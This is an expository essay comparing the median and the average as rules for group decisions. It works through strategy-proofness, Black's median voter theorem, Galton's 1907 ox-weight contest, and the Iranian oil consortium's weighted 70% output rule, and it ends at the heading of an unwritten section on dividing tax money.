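# Median and average as rules for collective decisions

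## Median and average, and what it means for a result to respond

Social choice theory studies how groups turn their members' views into one decision. Elections are the best-known case, but the theory also covers committees that must settle on a number, such as the size of a budget, the price a cartel will charge or the estimate an expert panel will publish. Each member submits a report, and the list of all reports is the group's profile. The group uses a rule, which assigns a result to every possible profile.

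Two of the simplest rules are the median, which is the middle report, and the average, which is the sum of the reports divided by their number. On many profiles they give similar results, but they respond differently when a member revises a report, when someone joins the group, or when votes pass from one member to another. They therefore give members different amounts of influence and different reasons to be honest.

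### The two rules

The median of an odd number of reports is the middle one when they are put in ascending order. With an even number there are two middle reports, and Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three ways of dealing with them: adopt a fixed convention such as always picking the lower one, accept every value from the lower to the higher, or choose between the two at random. Statisticians usually take the midpoint. The choice of method can determine whether a member has any reason to turn up and vote.

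The median requires only that the possible values have an order, so a panel can take the median of school grades or of verdicts like "unlikely" and "very likely". The average requires numbers with meaningful distances between them. Dietrich and List give the example of earthquake severity, which one could measure on a linear or a logarithmic scale. Suppose two experts report 10 and 1,000 on the linear scale. Their average is 505. On the logarithmic scale the same reports are 1 and 3, and their average is 2, which corresponds to 100 on the linear scale. If nothing favours one scale over the other, neither average means much. Temperature avoids this problem because averaging in Celsius and then converting to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first.

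Both rules also work when members have unequal weights, as shareholders do. The weighted average is the sum of each report times its member's weight, divided by the total weight. The weighted median is the first report, counting up from the lowest, at which the running total of weights reaches half the total weight. Suppose three members report 10, 20 and 30 and hold 1, 1 and 3 votes. Half the total weight is 2.5. The running total is 1 at the lowest report, 2 at the next and 5 at the last, so the weighted median is 30, while the weighted average is 24. Replacing "half" with some other share gives a quantile rule. The companies of the Iranian oil consortium used one of these, with unequal weights, to set their yearly output.

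### Distances and squared distances

Each rule also gives the result closest to the reports, under some measure of closeness. The median minimizes the sum of the distances from the result to each report.

Suppose five members report 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, and the result is 40. The distances from the result to the reports are 30, 20, 10, 0 and 60, which total 120. Lowering the result by one unit brings it closer to three reports (10, 20 and 30) and further from two (40 and 100), so the total falls by one. The same happens at every step until the result reaches the median, 30, where the total is 110. Another step down would bring the result closer to only two reports and further from three, so the total would rise. The argument depends only on how many reports lie on each side, not on how far away they are. With an even number of reports, every point between the two middle ones gives the same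 lowest total. If members have weights, the total weight on each side replaces the number of reports.

The average is the result with the smallest sum of squared distances to the reports. For a result x, the slope of this sum is twice the sum of the differences between x and each report, so it is zero only at the average, where the differences above and below cancel out. In the example the average is 40. The reports deviate from it by −30, −20, −10, 0 and +60, which add up to zero, and the squares add up to 5,000. At the median, 30, the squares add up to 5,500. Squaring makes a distant report count for much more than a near one, which is why the single report of 100 can keep the average ten units above the median. Dietrich and List treat the two rules as members of one family, in which each rule raises the distances to some power and picks the result with the smallest total. Power 1 gives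 the median, power 2 gives the average, and other powers give other rules.

### What happens when one report moves

A result responds to a change if it moves at all, but how far it moves and whether it moves in the right direction also matter. The economist Duncan Black took up the subject early, in *The Elasticity of Committee Decisions with Alterations in the Members' Preference Schedules* (1949). "Elasticity" is the economists' word for how strongly one quantity reacts to another. The 1987 edition of the text opens with a cartel whose members fix a price once a year by simple majority. Nothing in the market has changed since the last meeting, so the old price would stand, but one firm is considering using favours or threats to change other firms' votes. Black wanted to measure how much the price would move if the firm succeeded.

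The earlier reports of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 have median 30 and average 40. If the member who reported 100 reports 200 instead, the median stays at 30 and the average rises to 60, which is more than four of the five members asked for. Even a report of one million would leave the median at 30. This is what people usually mean when they call the median robust.

A change in one person's report can sometimes move the median more than the average. Suppose five members report 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100, so the median and average are both 50. If the middle member goes from 50 to 100, the median rises to 100, while the average rises only to 60. The median moves by half the scale because no other report is near the middle.

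When n members report numbers between 0 and 1, one member can change the sum of the reports by at most 1, and therefore the average by at most 1/n, whatever the others report. Every member can also move the average by at least 1/(2n), since even someone who reports 0.5 can raise or lower that number by 0.5.

How far one member can move the median depends on the profile. Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith studied this in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (2011) because they wanted to publish statistics with enough random noise to hide any one person's data, and the noise needed depends on how much one person can change the published figure. In their worst case, just over half the reports are 0 and the rest are 1, so a single member who switches from 0 to 1 moves the median from one end of the scale to the other. With 101 members, the same switch moves the average by less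 than one hundredth.

That is the extreme case. When one report changes, the median moves by at most one place in the old order, so it cannot pass the reports on either side of its old position. Nissim and colleagues show that the most one member can move the median is the larger of the two gaps between it and its neighbours. This is 10 units for the reports 10, 20, 30, 40, 100 and 50 units for 0, 0, 50, 100, 100. If the three middle reports coincide, no single member can move the median. If the reports are spread evenly over the scale, the gap is 1/n of the scale, the same as the largest possible move of the average. So, roughly, the median is steadier when reports cluster around the middle more closely than an even spread would, and the average is steadier when they cluster less closely.

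### New members, new weights and the direction of change

A newcomer moves the average by the distance between the new report and the old average, divided by the new number of members. If a sixth member joins the group of five and reports 60, the average goes from 40 to 43.3. The average stays the same only if the newcomer reports exactly the old average. The effect on the median depends on the convention for choosing a median when the number of reports is even. If the group always takes the lower of the two middle reports, a newcomer at 60 leaves the median at 30, but a newcomer at 5 lowers it to 20.

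Shifting weight from one report to another also moves the weighted average in proportion to the amount shifted. The weighted median stays the same until the halfway mark falls on a different report, then jumps to that report.

Under both rules, changing one report never moves the result in the opposite direction. Dietrich and List point out the odd fact that a member can change the average by adopting it as a new report. If the member at 100 adopts the group's average of 40, the reports become 10, 20, 30, 40 and 40, and the average drops to 28. A member cannot change the median this way. If the member at 100 moved to the median of 30, the median would still be 30.

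### Reasons to report honestly

Whether a member wants to change the result depends on that member's preferences, which most of the theory assumes are single-peaked. This means that each member has one best point on the line, the peak, and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Müller and Puppe (2023), in *Strategy-proofness implies minimal participation under single-peakedness*, stress how little this requires. It only restricts how a member ranks options on the same side of the peak. A member whose peak is 30 must prefer 40 to 50, and 25 to 20, but may prefer 50 to 25 or 25 to 50. The assumption is natural for things like a tax rate or a school-leaving age, but it can fail. For example, a resident may want a proper swimming pool or none at all, and like a small cheap one least.

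A rule is strategy-proof if no member can ever get a better result by misreporting. Under single-peaked preferences the median rule is strategy-proof because of the same unresponsiveness seen in the first example. If a member's peak lies below the median, a false report at or below the median doesn't change the result, and one above the median can only push the result up, away from the peak. The same holds in reverse for a member above the median, and a member whose peak is the median already has the best possible result. *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016) cites a stronger version, under which no group of members can gain by misreporting together. The average rule is not strategy-proof, since the member at 10 could report 0 and bring the result down from 40 to 38.

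This protection has a drawback when voting takes effort. Müller and Puppe imagine a faculty meeting on a Friday afternoon that has to split a budget between research and teaching. Everyone knows everyone else's favourite split, and nobody will attend unless attending changes the outcome. Under the average rule, each person can shift the result a little, so everybody comes if attending takes little enough effort. They prove that exactly one person attends under any strategy-proof rule that treats members alike and whose result moves whenever all members' favourite splits move in the same direction. That person's favourite split gives research either the smallest or the largest share of anyone's.

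The case of two voters shows why. With two reports, such a rule must either always pick the lower or always pick the higher. Suppose it picks the lower. Once the member with the lowest peak attends, nobody else can change the outcome by attending. The paper is about small committees, not large elections, and it shows that a rule which breaks ties by chance can get everybody to take part again. But the result does show that a rule can be perfectly safe against lying and still give most people no reason to vote.

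### The median and majority voting

The median is also linked to ordinary majority voting. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proposed comparing options two at a time. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a one-to-one majority vote. Grofman, in *Some notes on voting schemes and the will of the majority*, adds that members must vote according to their true preferences. There can be at most one Condorcet winner, because two would each have to beat the other.

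There may also be no Condorcet winner. If three members rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Vlek (2009), in *Duncan Black*, quotes Black's remark that this case is "by no means exceptional". Even when a Condorcet winner exists, some well-known rules, such as the Borda count, which gives points for position in each ranking, can elect a different option.

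Black proved in 1948 that the problem disappears if preferences are single-peaked along one line. With an odd number of members, the median peak, M, then beats every other option in a majority vote. Against any lower option, every member whose peak is M or higher prefers M, because M lies between the lower option and that member's peak. These members, including the one whose peak is M, are more than half of the group. Against any higher option, the members with peaks at M or lower form the majority for the same reason. With an even number of members, as Vlek notes, the two middle peaks can tie, and a chair has to decide.

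By the theorem, 30 is the Condorcet winner for the reports 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100. The average, 40, would lose to it by three votes to two. The theorem also explains why the highest member gains nothing by raising their report from 100 to 200. In a vote between 30 and 40, that member casts one vote for 40 either way, because a majority vote doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels.

All of this assumes that the options lie on a single line. Black's conclusion no longer holds when they differ in more than one respect, such as the level of taxes and how to spend them. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found that the average can then partly take the median's place. They give conditions under which the mean voter's favourite option, the one at the average of all positions, cannot lose if a rival needs 64% of the votes to replace it.

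## Guessing the weight of an ox (1907)

When a group is trying to get a fact right, one can compare each rule's result with the truth. The most famous example comes from a cattle show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The best guessers won prizes. The English statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, threw out 13 that were defective or illegible, and put the remaining 787 guesses in order.

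Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported that the middle guess was 1,207 lb and the dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb, an error of 9 lb, or 0.8%. He supposed that the average competitor was about as fit to judge the ox's weight as the average voter is to judge most political issues. On that basis, he concluded that the result did more credit to democratic judgment than one might have expected.

### Cranks and juries

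Galton chose the median because he saw the guesses as votes. If the crowd had to adopt a single figure, a majority would reject anything above the median as too high and anything below it as too low. He had made the same argument a week earlier in a letter to *Nature* about juries awarding damages and committees awarding grants. Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* (1924), quotes the letter's objection that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness."

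The Plymouth numbers support his point. One extra card with a joke guess of 10,000 lb would have raised the average by 11 lb but moved the median by half a place in the ranked guesses. In a jury of twelve, the same guess would have raised the average far more.

Pearson describes a method Galton devised in 1899 for finding a jury's median without each juror having to name a sum. Someone picks two sums, and the jurors raise their hands for less than the lower sum, something in between, or more than the higher one. If opinions follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, these counts are enough to calculate the median.

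### The letters and the corrected figures

Two weeks after the article, a correspondent named Hooker wrote to *Nature* that he wished Galton had given the average too. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) recounts that Hooker did not have the cards, so he averaged the percentiles in Galton's table and got about 1,196 lb. That was much closer to the reported weight than the median was. The physicist Oliver Lodge (1907) also wrote to Galton, asking for both the average and a weighted average.

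Galton replied in *The Ballot-Box* (1907) that the average of all the guesses was 1,197 lb. He gave the figure only to show how closely Hooker had estimated it from a short table, and did not mention that it was more accurate than the median. He declined to enter the technical dispute over medians and means. His point had been that a ballot must produce the median, whichever rule gives the better estimate.

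F. H. Perry-Coste, writing from Cornwall, had a different objection. He thought most entrants in such competitions were butchers, farmers and cattle men, so the result would be evidence about experts and have little bearing on voters. He knew a butcher's son under thirteen who was already one of the best judges in his district. Galton answered that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts, that the highest and lowest guesses were too wild for experts, and that people who know little about horses still bet on races. He admitted he had no facts to test this and suggested that future cards ask for the competitor's occupation.

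More than a century later, Wallis went through Galton's papers and found that the published figures for both the ox's weight and the median guess were wrong. The organizer's letter gives the weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, or 1,197 lb, and the middle guess, the 394th, was 1,208 lb. In his draft, Galton miscopied the weight as 1,198 lb but correctly gave the median's error as 11 lb, although his figures differed by only 10 lb. The published version kept the wrong weight and changed the median to 1,207 lb. With the correct figures, the median was 11 lb too high and the average was exactly right.

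Most people now know the version of the story that uses the average, because James Surowiecki told it that way at the start of *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). The economists Levy and Peart protested, in a passage that Overcoming Bias' *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds?* reproduces, that this was Surowiecki's tale and that Galton never defended the average. Bet On It's *Surowiecki's Levy and Peart's Mistake* offers a reason for Surowiecki's choice: an average can be more accurate than every guess, whereas the median of an odd number of guesses is always somebody's guess. At Plymouth the average only tied with the best guess, because one competitor had also guessed 1,197.

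### Why the average won

The average matched the ox's weight to the pound partly by luck. With 787 guesses and a standard deviation of about 62 lb, the average would typically vary by about 2 lb between crowds of this kind.

The median's error is harder to attribute to chance. Of the 787 guesses, 434 were above the true weight, 352 were below it and one was exact. If visitors had been equally likely to err in either direction, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than 1 in 200 such contests. In the kind of vote Galton described, a majority would also have rejected the true weight, 1,197 lb, as too low.

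Fewer guesses were too low than too high, but the low ones were further off. A quarter of the crowd guessed 1,162 lb or less, which is 46 lb below the median, while the top quarter began only 28 lb above it. The long lower tail pulled the average 11 lb below the median, to the ox's true weight. Wallis points out that dropping the same number of guesses from each end moves the average towards the median and makes it less accurate, so the "cranks" helped here. Pearson had noticed something similar when he averaged pairs of percentiles, such as the 25th and 75th, which gives 1,199 lb. Every pair he listed came closer to the true weight than the median did.

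A single contest isn't enough to show which rule is better in general, because that depends on how people's errors are distributed. If errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the chance of an error of size d is proportional to exp(−d²/2s²). Multiplying these terms gives the chance of a whole set of guesses and adds up the squared distances in the exponent. The value that makes the guesses most likely is therefore the one with the smallest sum of squared distances, which is the average. With such errors, in large groups, the median needs about 57% more guesses to be as precise as the average.

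If the chance of a guess falls off as exp(−d/b), where d is its distance from the true weight and b sets the spread, the same reasoning leads to the median. This "double exponential" distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal one, and with it, the average takes twice as many guesses to be as accurate as the median. With even heavier tails, the average can be useless however many people guess.

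The Plymouth guesses had heavy tails. Wallis calculates a kurtosis (a measure of how peaked and heavy-tailed a distribution is) of 6.01, compared with 3 for the normal distribution and 6 for the double exponential. This would favor the median if errors were symmetric around the ox's true weight, as both models assume. When errors are lopsided, the median and the average converge to different values as the crowd grows, and extra guesses make the median more stable without bringing it closer to the true weight.

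The average also depends on the scale, as in the earthquake example, but the effect at Plymouth is small because the guesses lie fairly close together. If Galton had averaged the logarithms of the guesses and converted back, he would have got between 1,195 and 1,196 lb, less than 2 lb below the ordinary average. The median would have been the same guess on either scale.

### When a larger group gets closer to the truth

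Dietrich and List open with the ox example, still using the uncorrected figures, and prove that the median finds the truth under certain conditions. Members must judge independently and be equally good at it. Each must also be "competent", meaning more likely than not to avoid guessing too low, and more likely than not to avoid guessing too high. As the group grows, the chance that more than half the reports are at or above the truth and more than half are at or below it approaches certainty, and when both hold, the median is exactly right.

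Competence in this sense is a demanding condition. The chance of a guess at or below the true weight and the chance of one at or above it add up to one plus the chance of an exact hit, so both can exceed one half only if exact hits are common or errors balance almost perfectly. At Plymouth one card in 787 was exact, and only 45% of the guesses were at or below the true weight. The median guess of a much larger crowd of the same kind would have been near 1,208 lb. The condition suits school grades better, where many examiners may give exactly the right mark.

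Dietrich and List call their assumptions idealized and prove a weaker version. It lets competence vary with circumstances, for instance because everyone has seen the same misleading evidence, as long as good circumstances are at least as likely as equally bad ones. Larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, but their probability of being right no longer approaches certainty. Dietrich and List also mention that a quantile rule can correct a known bias. At Plymouth, a quantile just under 45% would have given the true weight, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

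### Estimates that must fit together

Expert panels often estimate several quantities at once, and taking the median or the average of each quantity can then produce inconsistent estimates. In Dietrich and List's example, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. GDP must equal the product of the other two, and each expert's forecasts meet this condition.

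| | Output per worker (thousand euros) | Workers (million) | GDP (billion euros) | Output per worker × workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | about 3,016 | 3,090 |

The average fails because experts who give higher estimates of employment also give lower estimates of productivity. The average of the products is therefore smaller than the product of the averages, by exactly the size of the covariance of the two estimates, here about 74 billion. If the constraint were a sum, the average would satisfy it, but the median could still violate it. The median fails here because the middle estimate comes from Expert 3 on productivity and employment but from Expert 1 on GDP.

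Dietrich and List prove that no replacement rule avoids the trouble entirely. They require a rule to accept any consistent reports, return a consistent result, treat members alike, and favour neither side when the group splits between two complete sets of estimates. They also require that the result for each quantity depend only on the reports about that quantity, and that a member who adopts the group's result not change it. No rule can meet all these requirements when three or more estimates can be inconsistent together even though any smaller subset of them is consistent. The GDP example has this feature, and majority votes on logically linked yes-or-no questions run into the same difficulty.

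The panel could drop the requirement that each quantity depend only on its own reports, for example by multiplying the median productivity by the median employment to get a GDP of 2,756 billion. The figures are then consistent, but Expert 1, whose own GDP estimate is 2,900 billion, can gain by misreporting. If Expert 1 claims 27 million workers instead of 25 million, the median for employment rises from 26 to 27 million and the panel's GDP rises to 2,862 billion. Dietrich and List show that in such problems any rule that keeps the other four requirements lets someone, on some profile, pull an estimate their way by misreporting.

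The results also depend on which quantities the panel takes medians for and which it calculates from them. If it takes medians for productivity and GDP and derives employment, it gets 27.4 million workers instead of 26 million. This is harmless if everyone agrees which quantities are basic, but economists and climate scientists often cannot say which are. Medians are consistent with each other when the experts' estimates fall in the same order on every question, because the same expert then gives the median each time. This panel does not meet that condition, because Expert 1 gives the highest figure for productivity and the lowest for employment.

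### Is the median the only robust rule?

The median has a reputation for robustness when a group is deciding on a single quantity. *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (Nakada and Yoshimura, 2026) tries to derive the median rule from robustness without assuming strategy-proofness. It considers an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences over an ordered list of options, and allows a rule to return several options at once.

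Their main condition is peak-robustness. Whoever runs the vote may see only the voters' peaks, and many different preferences can have the same peaks. Peak-robustness requires that, whatever the hidden preferences, no option outside the result beats one inside it in a majority vote. Tail invariance requires that the result stay the same if the lowest and highest peaks change while the rest remain in between. Efficiency excludes any option that every voter likes less than some other option. According to their theorem, only the median rule meets all three conditions.

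The proof starts from Black's result that the median beats every other option, so a peak-robust rule must include it. Suppose the rule also returns an option above the median. Voters with peaks at or below the median are a majority, and for any option below the median there are preferences under which they all prefer it to the higher one. The rule must then return the lower option too, and the same reasoning in the other direction adds every other option. So the rule returns either the median alone or the whole scale. Efficiency allows the whole scale only when there are peaks at both ends. If those extreme peaks moved inward, the rule would have to return only the median, but tail invariance requires the result to stay the same. The rule can therefore never return the whole scale.

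That last step fails in some cases with five or more voters. With peaks of 0, 0, 50, 100 and 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, setting aside the lowest and the highest peak still leaves a 0 and a 100, so nobody can clear the ends of the scale without disturbing the middle. A rule that returns the whole scale whenever at least two voters are at each end, and the median otherwise, is absurd but meets all three conditions. Nakada and Yoshimura also discuss a stronger peak-robustness, under which no option at all may beat one in the result. This condition alone singles out the median.

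The more important assumption is majority rule. Peak-robustness amounts to electing the Condorcet winner, so if a rule must return a single option, this condition alone leaves only the median. The average fails because the median can beat it in a vote, which has little to do with outliers. Tail invariance is much milder, and even the "Olympic" average, which drops the highest and lowest marks and averages the rest, satisfies it. A group choosing a tax rate may well accept the majority condition, but someone estimating the weight of an ox has no obvious reason to, since the true weight would have lost a vote against the median.

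### Survey answers as training labels

A related question about robustness comes up when researchers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on survey data. In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) trained models to predict answers to 94 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in more than 120 societies about topics such as religion, politics and gender. They reduced the answers to each question to one label, using the median, the average or the most common answer. To limit what an outsider could learn about the labels from the finished model, they added random changes to the labels or to the training.

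At the same privacy setting, models trained on median labels predicted as well as or better than models trained on average labels, even though the median is more sensitive to a single answer in the worst case. One changed answer can move the median across the whole scale but can barely move the average of a large group. Labels based on the most common answer did much worse, perhaps because this method does not use the order of the answers on the scale.

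However, the experiment does not really test the worst case. The most successful method, randomized response, computes the label and then sometimes swaps it for another at random. The probability of a swap depends on the privacy setting and the number of possible answers, and is the same for a median as for an average. None of the methods in the study added noise in proportion to how far one respondent could move the median or the average, so the median's larger possible jumps did not lead to more noise. The worst case also requires answers split evenly between the two extremes, which is rare in surveys.

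Qi and colleagues also ran each experiment only once, with a fixed random seed, which makes small differences hard to interpret. Their best result with privacy protection had an average error of 8.9% of the answer scale, compared with 9.2% without protection. At that setting, randomized response would change a label on a four-point question less than once in a million times, so the added noise cannot explain the improvement.

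## The Iranian oil consortium and votes of unequal weight

Unlike the weight-guessing contest at Plymouth, where every card counted equally, the Iranian oil consortium's decision had no true answer, and some members had far more votes than others.

Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951 and pushed out BP, which had held the concession since 1909. The big Western companies then refused to market Iranian oil, and production stopped. After a CIA-assisted coup removed prime minister Mossadeq in August 1953, the American and British governments arranged for a consortium of companies to run the industry. A US Senate subcommittee later described these events in *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East* (1975). BP was to hold 40% of the consortium, Shell 14%, the French company CFP 6%, and five large American companies 8% each. Smaller American firms protested at being left out,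 so the five each gave up one percentage point to a new member, Iricon, which the smaller firms owned jointly. That left Exxon, Mobil, Socal, Texaco and Gulf (to use their later names) with 7% each.

Every year the companies had to decide how much oil Iran would produce. Each company named a level, and its vote was weighted by its share. Output was set at the highest level at which companies holding at least 70% of the shares had named that amount or more.

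This is a weighted quantile rule. At least 70% of the weight must lie at or above the result, so at most 30% can lie below it. The result is therefore the first report, counting up from the lowest, at which the running total of shares passes 30%. The weighted median would use 50% instead. No group of companies held exactly 30%, so the result is the same whether the total must reach 30% or pass it.

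The partners had reasons to want different levels of output. Blair (1977), in *Oil Companies Hold Down Production in Iraq*, describes how BP, Shell, Exxon and Mobil restricted output for decades in a concession they shared with CFP, while the French pressed for more. Additional Iraqi oil would have lowered prices or displaced oil from places where the American companies had larger stakes. Exxon, Mobil, Socal and Texaco had a similar reason to limit output in Iran, since they also owned the Saudi concession. The consortium's arrangement with Iran lasted until 1973, when, according to EBSCO, a new agreement made the companies buyers of Iranian oil instead of producers.

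### One year's vote

Iranian production rose from 1.05 million barrels a day in 1960 to 3.82 million in 1970, according to Brew's *Petroleum and Progress in Iran*. The reports below are invented, but their scale matches the mid-1960s and the shares are real. The companies with large concessions elsewhere ask for less.

| Company | Report (thousand barrels a day) | Share (%) | Running total from the top (%) |
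|---|---|---|---|
| Iricon | 2,800 | 5 | 5 |
| CFP | 2,600 | 6 | 11 |
| Shell | 2,400 | 14 | 25 |
| BP | 2,200 | 40 | 65 |
| Mobil | 2,000 | 7 | 72 |
| Gulf | 1,900 | 7 | 79 |
| Exxon | 1,800 | 7 | 86 |
| Texaco | 1,700 | 7 | 93 |
| Socal | 1,600 | 7 | 100 |

Companies with 65% of the shares support 2,200, short of the required 70%, so output is Mobil's figure, 2,000. The weighted median is BP's figure, 2,200, which would beat 2,000 by 65 to 35 in a majority vote weighted by shares. The 70% requirement therefore favours the companies that want less oil. The weighted average is 2,142.

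If Socal had asked for no oil, output would have stayed at 2,000, while the average would have dropped to 2,030. If BP had asked for 3,000, output would again have stayed at 2,000, and the average would have risen to 2,462. But if BP had asked for 1,500, output would have fallen to 1,500, against 1,862 for the average. The other eight companies held only 60% between them, so they could never set output above the level BP named, though BP also needed support from other companies to raise it.

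A level that BP supports needs another 30 points. Shell and any three of the seven smaller shareholders have enough, but Shell and two do not. Without Shell, it takes any five of the seven. Output is therefore either BP's report or the median of the other eight companies' reports with Shell's counted twice, whichever is lower. In the example, the median of these nine numbers is 2,000 and BP's report is 2,200, so output is 2,000.

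Although Iricon held a 5% share and Exxon 7%, their votes counted exactly the same, whatever the members reported. Yet Howard Page, Exxon's former Middle East coordinator, agreed when a senator asked him whether the small companies were there as "window dressing".

Black's question of how far a cartel's decision moves when one firm wins over another has a definite answer here. A company that wanted more oil could raise output to 2,200 by persuading Mobil to move up by 200. Persuading Socal to move up by 200 would achieve nothing. Under the average rule it would not matter which of the five American majors changed its mind, since an extra 200 from any of them adds 14. (The average also rewards exaggeration, which becomes important when voters divide tax money.)

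### Moving weight from one member to another

Suppose three members report 0, 40 and 100 and have weights of 45, 10 and 45. The running total of weights is 45 at the lowest report and 55 at the next, which is more than half of 100, so the weighted median is 40. The weighted average is 49.

| Weight moved from the first member to the third | New weights | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45, 10, 45 | 40 | 49 |
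| 4 points | 41, 10, 49 | 40 | 53 |
| 6 points | 39, 10, 51 | 100 | 55 |

Each point of weight transferred raises the average by one, because the two reports are 100 apart and the weights add up to 100. The first four points leave the median unchanged. Transferring two more raises it by 60, because the third member then has a majority alone. The same arithmetic applies when the weights belong to criteria instead of voters, as in an index that ranks countries.

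The consortium's own weights shifted when the five majors gave up a combined 5% to Iricon. With the shares first proposed and the same reports from the other eight companies, Mobil's figure would have had the support of only 68% of the shares, and output would have been Gulf's 1,900. In this example, the transfer raises output by 100 thousand barrels a day and the average by 50, from 2,092 to 2,142, but leaves the weighted median at 2,200. It also had a more lasting effect, which was to weaken the majors' power to limit output. Any four of them could have capped output with 8% each, because the remaining companies would have had only 68%, but with 7% each it took all five.

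### Weight and influence

Under the average rule, a member's influence equals its weight. If a member with 7% of the weight raises its report by 100, the result rises by 7, whatever the others have reported. The same change by a member with twice the weight raises the result by 14.

Under the median, or any other quantile rule, a small change in a report matters only if that report is currently the result. A natural measure of a member's influence is therefore how often their report is chosen. That depends on which groups of members have enough combined weight to carry a decision, and many different weights can produce the same groups. *Measuring Voting Power in Convex Policy Spaces* (2013) notes that three voters with weights 4, 3 and 2 who need 5 to pass a motion are in the same position as three voters with one vote each who need 2, because in both cases any two can pass a motion and no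 one can do so alone.

That paper extends measures of voting power, including the Shapley-Shubik index, from yes-or-no votes to decisions on a continuous scale, such as tax rates or spending. If voters join the supporters of a motion one by one, in random order, a voter's Shapley-Shubik index is the probability that that voter's arrival gives the supporters enough weight to win.

The consortium ranks the companies' reports from highest to lowest and adds up the companies' voting weights in that order. Output is the report of the company that brings the total to at least 70%. If every order of the nine reports is equally likely, the chance that a company's report becomes the output is its Shapley-Shubik index. The weighted median works the same way with 50% in place of 70%.

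| Company | Share, and influence under the average (%) | Chance of setting the result, 70% rule (%) | Chance of setting the result, weighted median (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 40 | 50 | 58.3 |
| Shell | 14 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Each of the five American majors | 7 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| CFP | 6 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Iricon | 5 | 5.4 | 4.8 |

Under both quantile rules, BP has more influence than its share and Shell has less. The measure has limits, since it gives BP a smaller chance of setting the result under the 70% rule than under the median, even though only the 70% rule lets BP cap output alone.

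In the example with weights of 45, 10 and 45, each member sets the median in a third of the orders, including the one with 10 points. Moving 4 points to the third member gives it 49% of the weight but leaves each member's influence at a third. Moving 6 points gives the third member 51% of the weight and all of the influence, because it then always sets the median.

### Countries of different sizes

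The same companies in the consortium tended to want less oil than the others every year, so the possible orderings of members by the amount they wanted were probably not equally likely. A member whose reports are usually near the middle sets the median more often than its weight suggests, and a member whose reports are always at one end sets it less often.

In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (2017), Kurz, Maaser and Napel asked how to weight the votes of countries in a council so that every citizen has the same influence. In their model, each country's delegate takes the position of its median citizen, and the council adopts the weighted median of the delegates' positions. A citizen then affects the council's decision only if they are their country's median citizen and the council adopts their delegate's position.

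In a country of n people, the chance of being the median citizen is 1/n. Suppose citizens of all countries draw their opinions independently from the same distribution. The median opinion in a country then varies in proportion to 1/√n, so the delegates of larger countries are more often close to the centre. If no country is too dominant, a delegate's chance of setting the result is roughly proportional to the country's weight times √n. Multiplying this by 1/n gives each citizen an influence proportional to the weight divided by √n. For citizens of all countries to have equal influence, the weight must be proportional to √n, so a country with four times the population should get twice the votes.

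The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that countries do not differ in their typical opinions. If they do, a large population no longer brings a delegate much closer to the centre of the council, and weights should be proportional to population. Kurz, Maaser and Napel found that modest differences between countries are enough. If instead each delegate reports the average opinion of the country's citizens and the council takes the weighted average, weights proportional to population give every citizen the same influence, however opinions are distributed.

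### How often a member gets its way

Political scientists have also used the word "responsiveness" in an older sense. Douglas Rae (1969) used it for the probability that a group's decision between two options agrees with a given voter's wish. This probability is also called the Rae index, which avoids confusion with the responsiveness of a result to a changed report.

The Rae index is closely related to power. Suppose the consortium votes on whether output should be at least some level, and each company is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. BP's vote then decides the outcome half the time. In the other half, BP still gets its way half the time by chance, so its Rae index is 75%. The same reasoning gives about 64% for Shell and about 56% for each smaller shareholder.

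Companies do not vote by tossing coins, though, and a group choosing a rule seldom knows how its members will vote in future. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) examines what a rule can guarantee without that knowledge. It requires only that, whatever the probabilities of the different patterns of votes, at least one member has a Rae index above one half. If nobody does, the group could always do the opposite of what its rule decides, and every member would get their way at least as often.

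Nakada and colleagues prove that the rules that meet this standard are exactly the weighted majority rules that never produce ties. If the heavier side always wins, more than half the weight gets its way in every vote. The weighted average of the members' Rae indices then exceeds one half, so at least one member's index must too. To prove the converse, they use a result from von Neumann and Morgenstern's work on game theory. It implies that if no set of weights keeps this average above one half, some pattern of voting leaves every member's index at one half or below.

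The consortium's 70% rule fails the test. Suppose that in 45% of votes every company except BP wants more oil. In the other 55%, the companies that want more are BP and, with equal probability, either Shell and two smaller shareholders or four smaller shareholders. The smaller shareholders are picked at random. Under this rule, the increase is rejected every time. BP gets its way in 45% of votes, each smaller shareholder in about 31% and Shell in 27.5%, so all nine companies lose more often than they win. If the consortium had required only a majority of the shares, every increase would have passed, and BP would have got its way 55% of the time.

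If a group holds a weighted majority vote on every possible level, asking each time whether the result should be at least that high, the result is the weighted median. The theorem therefore supports the median on each of these questions, although Nakada and colleagues deal only with choices between two options. The average can do much worse. Suppose three members with equal weights take turns reporting 100 each year while the other two report 40. The average is 60 every year. On whether to go above 50, the average gives each member their way one year in three, whereas the median, 40, does so two years in three. But the Rae index counts only how often a member wins, and a group that wants stronger wishes to carry more weight may still prefer the average.

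## Dividing tax money between two uses

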